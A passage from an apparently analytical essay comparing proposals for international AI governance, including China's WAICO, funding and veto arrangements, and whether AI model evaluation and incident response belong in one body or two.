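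WAICO's tasks overlap little with the Network's so far. The Russian report lists sharing technology, aligning national strategies, joint research and education, and bringing AI into industry and medicine, but not joint testing or incident response. Many members want access to AI more urgently than they want tests of the most advanced models, and WAICO seems designed for them.

A headquarters in Shanghai would give China some advantages. A host country grants visas, supplies many of the local staff, and can put informal pressure on officials who live there. China also keeps the official treaty documents and, according to La Verità, will run the organisation's operations in the meantime. The location would not by itself make the staff partial, and Washington and New York already host several secretariats.

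WAICO could treat all its members equally and still not be neutral in a dispute between China and the United States. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping criticised American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Guterres, by contrast, called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said every country needed a seat at the table.

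Chinese companies make some of the best models that anyone can download. If criminals misused one to attack a hospital in Indonesia, an office in Shanghai would have to investigate a company from its host country, just as an office in Washington would if the model were OpenAI's. Three safeguards would help in either city: staff whose governments cannot recall them, files that the host's police cannot search, and a second office elsewhere with authority to send alerts. It is unclear which of these WAICO will have.

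China backs WAICO. It is also open to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This puts China closer than the United States to the Finnish and Norwegian position, although China did not sign the call at its launch.

### Who would pay, and who could say no

The plans are more detailed about tasks than about money or votes. Some entries below are inferences from how a design would work.

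| Proposal | Who would pay | Who could block action |
|---|---|---|
| *Safer together* | The member in charge, a host country, or all members by GDP | Depends on the host chosen |
| Adan and colleagues | Members voluntarily, later by formula | Core members, under voting rules still to be written |
| Velasco and colleagues | The host for its summit, with continuing funds for the core team | The host, over its own summit's results |
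| Finnish and Norwegian call | Not stated | Not stated |
| Komaitis | Mostly each country, for its own institute | Nobody for the whole system, but anyone can withhold information |
| Britain's G20 plan | Britain in 2027, then the next chair | Any G20 member |
| WAICO | Unclear | Unclear |

A formal veto may matter less than the table suggests. Whatever the voting rules, a developer can refuse to share its logs, and its home government can encourage the refusal. If the body depended on voluntary access, the United States, and to a lesser extent China, would therefore have a practical veto over investigations even if the body never held a vote.

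Funding can work the same way. Britain could stop paying for its coordinating role at any time, and no other member could prevent it.

### One body or two

The Future Society wanted the Network to handle both evaluation and incidents, with agreed channels for emergencies, and suggested that some institutes might specialise in incident response. Adan and colleagues went less far, mentioning a standing group to monitor incidents. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call instead assigned shared incident reports to governments and regional organisations, and made the proposed institution responsible for standards and verification, with the power to convene states.

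That institution would call states together when an AI system crossed a capability threshold, whether or not it had caused harm. Evaluators could announce that a model had become dangerous before anyone had misused it, whereas a hotline used only after harm occurred would alert states too late. But a less capable model could do serious damage without crossing any threshold, and a body that watched only for capability would miss it.

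The best reason to combine evaluation and incident response is that few people can do either, so two separate organisations would compete for the same staff. An institute that has tested a model also knows how it behaves and probably has a contact at the developer, both of which would save time in an emergency.

The best reason to separate evaluation from incident response is that an evaluator may otherwise have to investigate its own mistake. If an institute tested a model and found nothing alarming, and the model then caused an incident that the test should have predicted, the institute's staff would have an interest in blaming something else. The United States faced this problem in transport. In 1974 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the department that regulates aviation, partly so that investigators could criticise the regulator.

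The conflict is strongest in the review after an incident and much weaker in the first hours, when the job is to confirm a report and warn people. Evaluators could therefore help with the emergency while people from other institutes led the review. This would require a written rule and perhaps one extra contract, which would cost much less than a second organisation.
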